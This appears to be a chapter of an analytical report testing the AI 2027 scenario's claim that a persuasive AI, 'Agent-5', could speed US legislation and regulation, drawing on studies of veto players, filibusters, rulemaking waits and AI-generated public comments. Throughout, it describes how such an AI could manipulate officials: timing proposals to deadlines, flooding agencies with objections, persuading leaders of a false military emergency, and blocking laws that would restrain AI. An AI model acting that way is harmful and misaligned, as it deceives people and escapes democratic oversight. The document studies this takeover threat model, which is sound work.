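2. If it would remain, can someone lawfully waive it, and how many people must agree to the waiver?

The answer to the second question should count everyone who must agree to a waiver, including anyone who can reverse it afterwards. If that is one person, as with the Texas judge, persuasion can shorten the wait almost as easily as it can resolve ordinary disagreement. If only a new act of Congress can remove the wait, Agent-5 first has to win a vote in both chambers, which may take longer than waiting. If no waiver is possible, AI labor may still shorten a delay caused by mental work, but it won't make concrete harden faster.

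By this test, the factory negotiation is a delay caused by disagreement. The site preparation would still be needed after everyone agreed, and no official can waive the digging. But an official might waive a rule against working at night, which would shorten the preparation.

### Where the test is hard to apply

Officials do not always give the real reason for a delay. *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* describes Potter's study of more than 11,000 regulations from 150 federal bureaus. Agencies moved significantly more slowly when the President, Congress or the courts were more likely to disagree with them, and the complexity of the rules did not explain the difference. Potter concludes that agencies slow down in the hope that the political climate will improve, and rush to finish rules while it is favorable. An agency doing this can always give some unfinished analysis as the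 reason.

Her finding helps the scenario's defenders, because it suggests that some delay that looks procedural is really disagreement, so *p* is larger than official explanations imply. But it also makes persuasion harder. If an agency is stalling because it fears Congress, convincing the agency that the rule is good will not end the delay. Agent-5 also has to win over Congress, or at least convince the agency that Congress will not act.

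A single delay can also have several causes. The White House office that reviews draft regulations took an average of 50 days per review from 1994 to 2011, according to *Statement #18* (2013) from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013, though the 2013 figure is high partly because the office was finishing old cases. Senior agency employees blamed worries about issuing controversial rules in an election year and slower consultation with other agencies, and some also mentioned a staff shortage. Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) reports that the underlying study interviewed only 14 people.

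If they were right, the test classifies each part of the 140 days differently. Persuasion could end the election-year worries, which are disagreement. The staff shortage is delay from work, which AI labor could relieve. The executive order that governs these reviews lets the office waive them, so in principle the office's consent alone could remove the whole delay. Official figures can also miss part of the delay. The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* describes informal reviews held before the official clock started, which often added months and in one case more than a year.

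Persuasion can move one applicant to the front of a queue, but it cannot shorten the wait for everyone, because they cannot all be first. Imagine an office that handles ten permit applications a week and has 300 waiting. A new application will wait 30 weeks, even if nobody objects to it, unless the director is persuaded to move it to the front. The office can then deal with it this week, and the other 300 applicants wait slightly longer. Agent-5 could skip most queues this way while it wanted only a few things. To get hundreds of factories approved at once, it would need the office to work faster, and the director would have to let AI decide the cases.

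## Veto points: when many people must each agree

The director of a permit office can move an application to the front of the queue without anyone else's agreement, but an act of Congress needs many people to agree. A bill has to pass several *veto points*, stages at which a person or body, called a veto player, can stop it. Agent-5 would have to win at every stage to get a law passed, while its opponents could block the law by winning at any one of them.

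### Who has to agree

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (2000) uses the term "veto players" for those who must agree before the status quo, the policy already in force, can change. In Greece one chamber of parliament must agree, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the President normally all must. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their wishes move further apart.

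Suppose the government spends $2 billion a year on robot factories. The President would like to spend $4 billion, the Senate $5 billion and the House $6 billion, and each prefers budgets closer to its own figure. The President would therefore prefer any budget between $2 billion and $6 billion to the present one. The Senate and House would accept everything in that range and more, so the President sets the limit. If he wanted to spend only $3 billion, the range would shrink to between $2 billion and $4 billion. If he wanted $1 billion, no increase could pass unless Congress overrode his veto.

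The Senate does not affect the range, because its figure lies between the other two, so any change that suits both of them also suits the Senate. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". Agent-5 could not widen the range by lobbying the Senate, however skilfully, but it could by lobbying the President. An approval chart with twenty boxes may therefore contain only three or four people whom an AI needs to persuade.

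Tsebelis's best example of the theory comes from Europe. Until 1987 each national government could in practice block most European legislation. The Single European Act then let a qualified majority of governments decide many questions, and within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. American history fits the theory less well. The political scientist David Mayhew counted important laws and found no significant difference when different parties held the White House and Congress, although the theory seems to predict fewer laws in those periods. Tsebelis replies that the Senate's rules give the minority party a veto even when the other party controls the White House and both chambers. That is plausible, but it means counting veto players predicts little unless one also knows the voting rule inside each.

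### The senator whose vote decides

Krehbiel bases his theory in *Pivotal Politics* on those voting rules. If all 100 senators are ranked from the one who likes a bill most to the one who likes it least, the 51st completes a majority. But opponents can usually filibuster, which means keeping the debate going until 60 senators vote to limit it. The decisive vote is therefore the 60th senator's, or the 67th's if the President vetoes the bill. Krehbiel argues that this makes gridlock normal, even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

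Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the theory with family leave. Congress twice passed bills that would have given workers unpaid leave, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed them in 1990 and 1992. Supporters had a majority but not the two thirds needed to override him. Bill Clinton signed a family leave act 16 days after he took office in 1993, so years of delay ended once voters replaced a single veto player.

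Persuading a legislature is easier than it looks because only the pivotal votes have to be won. If a bill already has 53 supporters in the Senate, Agent-5 needs seven more to reach 60, and it can pick the seven most willing of the other 47 senators. But those seven know their votes are decisive, so they can ask for a great deal in return, and the bill's opponents will lobby them too.

### From committee to signature

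A bill going through Congress faces obstacles from people who oppose it and from people who merely have other things to do first.

| Stage | Disagreement: who can stop the bill | Queue: what the bill waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair, or a majority of members | Hearings and a place on the committee's agenda |
| Senate floor | The majority leader, who decides what to call up | Floor time |
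| Limiting debate | 41 senators | Up to about two weeks if a smaller group resists |
| The other chamber | Its committee, its leaders or a majority | A place on a second, equally full schedule |
| President | The President, unless two thirds of each chamber override him | Nothing; he can sign the same day |

The Senate floor is an especially difficult stage. According to Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, a bill gets through either when every senator consents or when its supporters complete the lengthy process of ending a filibuster. A single senator can also place a "hold", an informal notice that she will object. The majority leader can ignore a hold but usually respects it, because the senator may otherwise start a filibuster.

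The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* calculates how long a group too small to block a bill can still delay it. Supporters move on a Monday to take up the bill and immediately ask for a vote to limit debate, which the rules schedule for Wednesday. Opponents can then use up to 30 more hours, which is almost four days if the Senate sits for eight hours a day. Once the Senate agrees to take up the bill, opponents can repeat the process on the bill itself, so the final vote comes on the 15th calendar day. The Senate could finish in about a week if it sat through the nights and a weekend.

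These procedural delays disappear if no senator objects. *Senate Unanimous Consent Agreements* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that senators can set almost any procedure they like for a bill by unanimous consent. Agent-5 would therefore need to persuade 60 senators to make the law possible, and could save about two weeks by persuading the other 40.

Two weeks is very short compared with the years many bills take. The *shortest lawful time* for a process is how long it would take if everyone consented at once and all work were instant, leaving only legally required waits. For an act of Congress, that is about a day. Almost all the time beyond that goes to disagreement, drafting or queues, which helps the case of the scenario's defenders.

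The queue matters more if Agent-5 wants many laws. A contested bill can take 11 days of Senate sessions, so a Senate that met on 165 days in a year and did nothing else could pass 15 such bills. The Congressional Research Service adds that floor time is scarcest near the end of a two-year Congress, when every bill that has not become law dies. A senator who cannot stop one bill can then threaten to delay others until she gets what she wants.

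Congress gets around the shortage by putting many policies into one bill. It can also use budget reconciliation, a procedure for taxes and spending that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. NOTUS's *Fewer Debates and Laws, More Nominees* counts 12 approved reconciliation bills since 2001. An AI seeking money for factories might need only 50 senators and the Vice President, but one seeking to repeal safety rules would usually need 60.

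### Seventy approvals in Oakland

Even after Congress has acted, a program may need many more people to agree. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied one such case in *Implementation* (1973). The federal Economic Development Administration (EDA) had promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works, including an aircraft hangar and a terminal, meant to create permanent jobs for minority workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed to be in favor, and there was little conflict. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that almost nothing had happened on the ground several years later, for reasons Pressman and Wildavsky called "prosaic and everyday".

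They counted 70 separate agreements that the program needed. If each has an 80% chance of being reached and none affects the others, the chance of reaching all 70 is 0.8^70, or about one in six million. Even at 99% each, the chance of reaching all 70 is only about 49%.

A very persuasive AI would get an approval almost as quickly as an irresistible one, but it could be much less likely to get all 70. Raising its chance of getting each approval from 99% to 99.9% would raise its chance of getting all of them from 49% to 93%.

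But the calculation greatly overstates the chance of failure. Elinor Bowen, a political scientist, replied in 1982 that people who want a program can try again after a refusal, combine several approvals into one package, create a bandwagon, or drop the parts that cause trouble. Each tactic makes success much more likely, even if the chance of a single approval stays at 80%.

| Tactic | Chance that everything succeeds |
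|---|---|
| 70 separate approvals, one try each | 1 in 6 million |
| 70 approvals, up to three tries each | 57% |
| Ten packages of seven approvals, one try each | 11% |
| Ten packages, up to three tries each | 92% |
| Five approvals at 80%, after which momentum raises the other 65 to 99% | 17% |

The calculations in the table favor Bowen because they treat a second request as being as likely to succeed as the first, and a package as no harder to approve than a single item. People who have refused once often refuse again. Retries also take time, so an AI could get every approval but get them too late.

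The original calculation gives such a low probability mainly because it assumes that none of the 70 decisions affects the others. Suppose instead that all 70 officials follow the mayor, who has an 80% chance of saying yes. Each official still has an 80% chance of approving, but the whole program now also has an 80% chance, rather than one in six million.

Officials in *AI 2027* are much closer to the second case, since most of them take advice from the same AI. If Agent-5 recommends a policy, dozens of nominally separate approvals may arrive together. But if one official proves that Agent-5 has been lying, the other 69 have the same reason to stop trusting it.

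Alexander (1989) tested the original model in *Improbable Implementation* and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how programs are carried out. The one-in-six-million figure is best treated as a warning about long chains of consent, not as an estimate of how often governments fail.

### What support buys

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, measures how often proposals succeed when powerful people or large majorities want them. It analyzes 1,779 proposals from survey questions Gilens had collected, which asked Americans between 1981 and 2002 whether they favored a particular change in national policy. Gilens checked whether the government made each change within four years. When about 80% of the public favored a change, the government adopted it about 43% of the time.

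Support from affluent Americans or organized interest groups made a large difference to a proposal's chances, but even with strong support it was more likely to fail than pass within four years. Proposals passed about 45% of the time when four in five affluent Americans supported them, compared with 18% when only one in five did. With strong interest-group support, the rate was 47%.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They used a random sample of lobbyists to choose 98 issues, which they followed for up to four years between 1999 and 2002. Policy did not change in about 60% of cases, despite the millions of dollars people spent trying to change it. When it did change, it often changed substantially. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

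Both studies count against the idea that ordinary lobbying, done well, gets quick results, but neither is much evidence of what a far better lobbyist could do. Gilens measured what the public wanted, which a senator can ignore if her party's leaders or her donors want something else, whereas Agent-5 would be lobbying the senator herself. Baumgartner and his colleagues found that money bought little, partly because both sides usually had some and well-funded groups often had poorly funded allies. No lobbyist in their sample was the most trusted adviser of people on both sides of an issue.

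Both studies are also observational, so proposals with strong support may differ from others in ways that affect their chances. For instance, Congress may have already passed the popular and easy ones. The data do establish that the status quo has a strong advantage under human lobbying. How much of that advantage would remain against Agent-5 depends on how many proposals failed because people disagreed and how many because the agenda was full, and neither study separates the two.

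### Laws passed in days

Congress has sometimes acted very quickly. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, both chambers authorized the use of military force, with one vote against in the House and none in the Senate. The House received the final version of the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, on October 23, and President George W. Bush signed it three days later.

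In March 2020 the House passed the first emergency spending bill for COVID-19 on a Wednesday, the Senate passed it on Thursday, and President Trump signed it on Friday. Later that month Congress took eight days to get from a first Senate draft to the CARES Act, an economic rescue package of about $2.2 trillion that the Senate passed 96–0.

These laws went through the same constitutional process in Congress as bills that take years. Committees, floor time and the 60-vote threshold caused almost no delay, because nearly everyone who could have used them to stall a law wanted it to pass. These laws are the best evidence for the reply to the structural objection, which is that much legislative delay that looks procedural is really caused by disagreement.

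These cases are weaker evidence that an AI could produce such agreement. Every member of Congress had seen the towers fall or the hospitals fill up, so nobody had to persuade them that there was an emergency. Agent-5 would need a comparable emergency. In the scenario, its warnings about terrifying Chinese weapons serve as one, but most members would have to take the evidence on trust.

A law passed quickly can last much longer than the agreement behind it. Congress set several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them, but it set no end date for the 2001 authorization of force, and presidents were still relying on it two decades later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the AI's effect on attitudes had faded within months. If Congress had passed a permanent law in the meantime, the fading would not help much, because the same veto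 points would protect the law from repeal.

### The federal fight over state AI laws

American AI policy provides an example from outside an emergency. In May 2025 the House passed H.R. 1, a large tax and spending bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal funding. Because the bill used budget reconciliation, the ban's supporters did not need 60 votes, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

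The vote count exaggerates how unpopular the ban was. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and the ban was going to lose. But its supporters could not find even a simple majority, although they had a friendly White House and, as The Conference Board's *Executive Order Seeks to Block State AI Regulations* notes, OpenAI and Google had advocated such a moratorium.

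Typical corporate lobbyists had a sympathetic President, a bill that had to pass and the easiest voting rule available, and they lost. Their defeat weakens the claim that the story of *AI 2027* would work with a typical corporate lobbyist. An AI might have done better by finding out months earlier what each reluctant senator would accept. But the disagreement was real, and some of it came from Republican senators and governors who wanted to keep laws their own states had already passed.

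Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. It also told agencies to consider withholding federal money from states with such laws. The task force began work in January 2026.

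The President could give these instructions without asking Congress, but his order could not repeal a state law. In the order, he also asked his advisers to draft a statute that would override conflicting state laws, but Congress would have to pass it and had already rejected the moratorium. The Conference Board expected states to challenge the order in court, partly because Congress had just refused to do what the President wanted. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* still described Congress as gridlocked.

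Meanwhile, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in the first half of 2025, according to a count cited by the Conference Board. An AI that wanted no state regulation could try to persuade Congress once to block it, or try to persuade 50 state governments not to regulate. The state route would be easier to start but harder to finish, because the AI would have to repeat it every year.

### Europe postpones its own rules

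The European Union amended its AI Act much faster than it had enacted the original. The original took more than three years to get from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, a little over eight months later.

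The Commission had to propose the amendment, and then both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments had to agree, as with the original act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, the amendment postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of those duties would otherwise have applied from August 2, 2026, six days after the amendment took effect.

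That date probably explains much of the speed. Opponents of a legislative proposal can usually get what they want by waiting. Here, waiting would have brought the old rules into effect before many companies and regulators were ready for them, so anyone who wanted a postponement had to compromise before August. Amending the act was also a much smaller job than writing it.

An adviser as good as Agent-5 would look for deadlines like this one. It could hold back a proposal until a law was about to expire or a duty was about to begin, then offer it as the only way to avoid something worse. Eight months is still a long time in *AI 2027*, where only about three months pass between Agent-4's exposure and the probable loss of control.

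### When delay helps the AI

Tsebelis points out that anyone who likes the status quo should like whatever makes it hard to change. In the United States, the status quo is that companies may keep developing more capable AI unless somebody stops them, so veto points also slow down efforts to restrain them.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI,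 as a priority for the next Congress. This resembles the tactic Bowen describes of giving up part of a policy to get the rest through.

If nobody yet supported such a ban, its advocates would have to persuade at least 279 people: 218 members of a full House, 60 senators and the President. An AI that wanted to stop the ban would need to persuade only 41 senators, or the President and the 34 senators needed to prevent a veto override. In practice, a single committee chair might be enough. Any persuader is far more likely to succeed at blocking a law than at passing one.

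The AI Futures Project faced the same problem when it moved from forecasting to recommending. Its July 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls for the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each could verify, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. AI companies would share nearly everything about their research except the models themselves, and inspectors would track the world's main concentrations of AI chips. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that the group thinks a good plan is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it.

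Many readers also doubted that governments would listen. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, lists their objections, starting with "America would never do it" and then the same objection about China. Kyle Corbitt found the technology roughly plausible but the politics naive, and could not imagine voters in Canada letting China build thousands of data centers there in 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, thinks it is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because a weaker version would still help.

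Other critics disagree with the plan's aim or method. The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the assumption that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful, so he sees little reason for such a plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people using AIs to help with alignment work would probably settle on wrong answers. He would prefer a complete shutdown, and hopes Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to order one. The AI Futures Project thinks a shutdown would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept.

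thezvi answers the objection about America with "Not with that attitude". He adds that the government's recent response to powerful AI models would itself have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. That is a fair point about executive action, which can change quickly, but a lasting agreement with China also has to survive the next President and perhaps the Senate. In the plan itself, voters make AI the main issue of the 2028 presidential election and the new government acts in 2029. The group's default forecast had superintelligence taking off in 2030, so one lost year would use up most of the margin.

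If veto points would stop Agent-5 from taking over Washington, they would probably also obstruct efforts to stop the AIs. In the scenario's October 2027, OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 without a new law, while the people who want it to stop need six votes on a committee of ten and have four.

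## Comment periods and other waits in making regulations

A regulation needs the consent of far fewer people than an act of Congress. The head of an agency and a few White House officials are usually enough. But an ordinary regulation with large economic effects takes about three months even if nobody objects, because the law requires waiting periods, while Congress could pass a law in about a day if every member agreed.

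### From draft to effective date

Suppose the Transportation Department wants to let driverless trucks carry parts between robot factories. Its staff draft a rule and estimate the costs and benefits. The department sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant regulations. The department then publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment. The staff read the comments, revise the rule and write an explanation of it. OIRA reviews the rule again, and the department publishes the final version. The trucks can start driving after one more waiting period.

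Two statutes and an executive order create most of these waits. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the comment period and a wait after publication. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lengthens that wait for *major rules*, mostly those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires the two White House reviews.

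| Step | Length | Where the delay comes from | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | No limit | The work itself | The agency |
| First White House review | Up to 90 days, with extensions | Executive Order 12866 | OIRA, which can waive it, or the President |
| Comment period | Usually 30 to 60 days | Administrative Procedure Act, which sets no length; the executive order recommends 60 days | The agency, unless another statute sets the length |
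| Answering comments | No limit | Administrative Procedure Act and court decisions | The agency |
| Second White House review | Up to 90 days, with extensions | Executive Order 12866 | OIRA or the President |
| Publication to effective date | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Administrative Procedure Act; Congressional Review Act | Congress, or an official who can use an exception |

The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency to let people submit "written data, views, or arguments" and to consider them, but it sets no general minimum for the comment period. Agencies commonly allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*. The executive order recommends at least 60 days "in most cases", but Regulation Writers' *Executive Order 12866*, a copy of the order as amended in 2025, includes a clause that prevents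 anyone from enforcing it in court. Allowing only a day or two would still be risky, because courts have required agencies to let the public participate meaningfully.

Executive Order 12866 is still in use. The government web page *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed Homeland Security rule on fees that OIRA received for review on August 20, 2026. But President Trump has changed how the order works. In February 2025 he ordered that the reviews also cover independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (Federal Register, 2025). The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* describes how he also revoked President Biden's 2023 changes to the process. In October 2025 OIRA gave itself 28 days to review actions that reduce regulation and 14 days for rules it calls "facially unlawful", according to E&E News' *White House sets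 new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda*.

None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, so an AI that had persuaded the President could remove the White House reviews for every agency at once. But presidents also use this power to add work. Independent agencies now face a review they used to avoid, and the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes that Trump requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one.

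Most regulations are too minor for these waits to matter much. Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, counted 373 final and proposed rules in October 2026, and the *Federal Register* marked only 22 of them as significant. A policy as large as the zones in AI 2027 would be among the few that go through every step.

### Measured times and a fast calendar

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 rules that agencies completed between January 2006 and May 2008 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the sample was not representative and that agencies kept little data on how they spent the time. A later study by Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found that the rules with the largest economic effects took about two and a half years on average, counting from when an agency first listed a rule in its published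 agenda. Legal Planet reported in 2016 that the average at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was almost four years.

Those figures are at least ten years old, but newer ones exist for the White House review, which averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) counts 449 reviews in 2025 and puts the typical length at roughly two and a half months.

A fast calendar for a major rule might take 250 days: 30 for drafting, 50 for the first review, 60 for comments, 50 for the second review and 60 between publication and the effective date. The table shows how the total changes with the speed of the other steps.

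| Calendar, in days | Drafting | First review | Comments | Second review | Before effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews at the 1994–2011 average | 30 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 250 |
| Reviews at the 2025 pace | 30 | 75 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 300 |
| Reviews at the 28-day limit | 30 | 28 | 60 | 28 | 60 | 206 |
| One-day reviews | 30 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 152 |
| One-day drafting and reviews, shorter comment period | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 60 | 93 |

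The five calendars leave out the time an agency needs to read and answer comments, and they do not allow for disagreement. Even the longest is therefore shorter than the time taken by the fastest rule in GAO's sample.

Even if each review takes only a day, the process takes 152 days. AI can speed up the drafting, which takes 30 of those days. The President can change the recommendation of 60 days for comments but cannot abolish the comment period, because a statute requires one. A statute also requires the last 60 days. Only a new act of Congress or an exception in existing law can remove either requirement completely.

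A rule that is not major has to wait only 30 days after publication before taking effect, which shortens the fastest timeline to about two months. The 30-day wait does not apply if the rule grants an exemption or relieves a restriction, as permission for driverless trucks probably would. The Administrative Procedure Act therefore makes it slightly faster to loosen a rule than to tighten one. But the agency must still take comments first, and a major rule must still wait 60 days.

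At the usual pace of government, the 60 days for comments and 60 days before the effective date make up only about 8% of a four-year process. If AI and persuasion removed everything else, the process would take four months instead of four years. That speedup supports the scenario's defenders. But four months is still longer than AI 2027 allows between the leak and the probable loss of control. A major regulation that an agency started drafting after the leak would therefore probably take effect too late, whether its purpose was to help OpenBrain or to restrain it.

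### Drafting with Gemini

The Transportation Department has already tried to speed up drafting, the first step. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days.

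His 30 days end just as the first White House review begins. They match the drafting time in the 250-day calendar, so the other 220 days would remain even if his plan worked. The plan could still save a lot of time, because writing and revising a complex regulation can take months or years.

Some of the work may also move to a later step. In the demonstration, Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people have to obey. Another expected the staff's job to become proofreading. The department had fewer people to do it, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office.

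AI models have improved a great deal since then, and Agent-5 would not leave out the binding text. It could also write the reasons a court expects an agency to give. If the official who signs the rule still reads it, her reading might then be the slowest part of drafting.

Zerzan told colleagues that the department did not need perfect rules. "We want good enough," he said. "We're flooding the zone." But if every agency produced drafts in 20 minutes, the drafts would soon pile up at OIRA, which would have to waive reviews, hire more people or let an AI review them. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency proposed in 2025 to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, which would create the same backlog. An agency generally has to issue a new rule to repeal an old one, so each repeal normally needs its own comment period, though an agency can run many at once.

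### AI-written comments and AI sorting

After the comment period closes, the agency must consider the comments and answer the significant points. In most cases the law sets no deadline for this work, and AI can either lengthen or shorten it.

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. He submitted them through a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the plan. People he asked to tell them apart from human comments did no better than chance. His model was far weaker than today's, so agencies are unlikely to spot AI-written comments by reading them.

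But a large number of comments does not always slow an agency down. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, many produced with simple software. The commission voted for the repeal about seven months after proposing it. Its majority had wanted the repeal from the start, while the California board that sent back its gas-heater rules was divided. The comments in California may have mattered mostly because they gave hesitant members a reason to vote no.

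Federal agencies have used AI for years to sort comments into categories, according to ProPublica. Sorting saves a lot of time with form letters, because thousands of people make the same point and one answer is enough. It would help less if an AI wrote 10,000 comments that each raised a different technical objection, and an agency that ignored a significant objection could lose in court. With Agent-5 the agency might answer them all overnight, but without it the work could take months. The few people with access to Agent-5 could therefore delay a rule they disliked by filing thousands of objections, and speed up a rule they wanted by answering objections quickly.

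Good comments can also cause delay. The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency cannot include a provision in a final rule unless it clearly told the public in the proposal that it was considering that provision. If a comment persuades the agency to do something quite different from what it proposed, the agency may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. A skilled drafter can reduce this risk by describing several options in the original proposal.

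### Rules that skip the comment period

An agency can avoid the comment period if its rule falls under an exception. Three exceptions in the Administrative Procedure Act are especially relevant to AI 2027.

- *Good cause* applies when an agency finds that taking comments would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must publish its reasons with the rule. Good cause can also remove the 30-day and 60-day waits before a rule takes effect.
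- *Military and foreign affairs* rules need no comment period. They are also exempt from White House review, except for those on government purchasing and on trade in non-defense goods and services.
- *Contracts and grants* are exempt too, along with public property, loans and benefits.

The contracts exception covers general rules about contracts. AI 2027 creates the Oversight Committee by amending a single contract, which is not rulemaking.

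The agency itself decides whether it has good cause, so at first a persuader has to convince only the agency's leaders and perhaps OIRA. Agencies can also drop safeguards they adopted voluntarily. For decades, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took comments on its grant rules although the act did not require it to. The department ended that policy in March 2025 (Yale Journal on Regulation, *Trump Regulatory Policy*, 2025).

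GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) measures how often agencies skip the comment period for major rules. Of the 1,177 major rules issued from January 2013 to January 2025, GAO identified 128, or 11%, that agencies had issued as interim or direct final rules without first publishing a proposal. An *interim final rule* generally takes effect before the public has commented, and the agency usually invites comments afterwards. A *direct final rule* takes effect on a set date unless someone objects, so agencies use it for changes they expect nobody to oppose.

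For the 116 interim rules, agencies gave these legal grounds, sometimes more than one for the same rule:

| Legal ground | Interim final rules |
|---|---|
| Good cause | 82 |
| Another statute | 53 |
| Public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts | 11 |
| Military or foreign affairs | 3 |

GAO did not judge whether the agencies were right to use these exceptions. Agencies can apply the military category broadly. One of the military rules set up procedures for a program that helps service members return to civilian life.

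Agencies issued 45 of the 128 rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, but no more than ten in any year outside the pandemic. Only a third of the interim rules that responded to COVID-19 gave information on economic effects, compared with 93% of those issued before the public health emergency. An AI that convinced officials of a military emergency could therefore get rules issued faster and with less analysis for anyone to check.

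Interim rules can last a long time. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules GAO reviewed, and one rule drew 120,000 or more, but GAO found no later final rule for 64 of the rules. An interim rule that stays in effect becomes the status quo, which its opponents then have to change.

GAO's figures end on the day Trump returned to office, and he has since encouraged agencies to use good cause more often. In April 2025 he told them to use it to repeal regulations that are plainly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. He argued that the decisions gave agencies "ample cause and the legal authority to immediately repeal" such rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*. OIRA repeated the advice in October 2025 for cases where an agency is convinced that a rule is unlawful and has a reasonably good chance of winning in court.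 The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports that some legal scholars seriously questioned whether this was lawful or wise. People would often want to comment on whether a rule is unlawful, even when the agency thinks the answer is plain.

### A 60-day wait that agencies often cut short

Agencies often fail to observe the 60-day wait under the Congressional Review Act. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) examined the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025. For 119 of them, about a quarter, the agency set too early an effective date without claiming an exception. Agencies claimed an exception for another 82.

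Some of the 119 rules missed the requirement by only a few days, but 43 allowed less than half the required time. Congress received some rules after they were supposed to have taken effect. The start date is part of the problem. The 60 days start when the *Federal Register* publishes the rule or when both chambers have received paper copies, whichever is later, and the act does not define receipt. The Energy Department sometimes allows 75 days to be safe. HHS, which issued 53 of the 119, sometimes started counting before official publication because its long rules can take weeks to process.

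An agency that cuts the 60 days short has little reason to fear a lawsuit, because the act bars judicial review of failures to follow it, and most courts have read that bar broadly. The act also lets the President end the wait by executive order if he determines that national security or an emergency requires it. Under the earlier test for sorting delays, the wait can therefore depend on one person's consent, and an AI that the President trusted could probably persuade him to end it.

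The wait exists to give Congress time to reject a rule. But a resolution rejecting one needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and a president rarely wants to cancel his own administration's rules. Congress has overturned only 42 rules this way since 1996.

### When an agency skips a step unlawfully

Courts enforce the comment period more strictly. If someone with the right to sue challenges a rule, a judge can set it aside because the agency skipped the comments without good cause. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally read the good cause exception narrowly. Congress intended this, since the Senate committee that worked on the Administrative Procedure Act did not want the exception to become an "escape clause". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains that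 the attorney general published a guide soon after the act passed, which gave immediate safety as an example of good cause.

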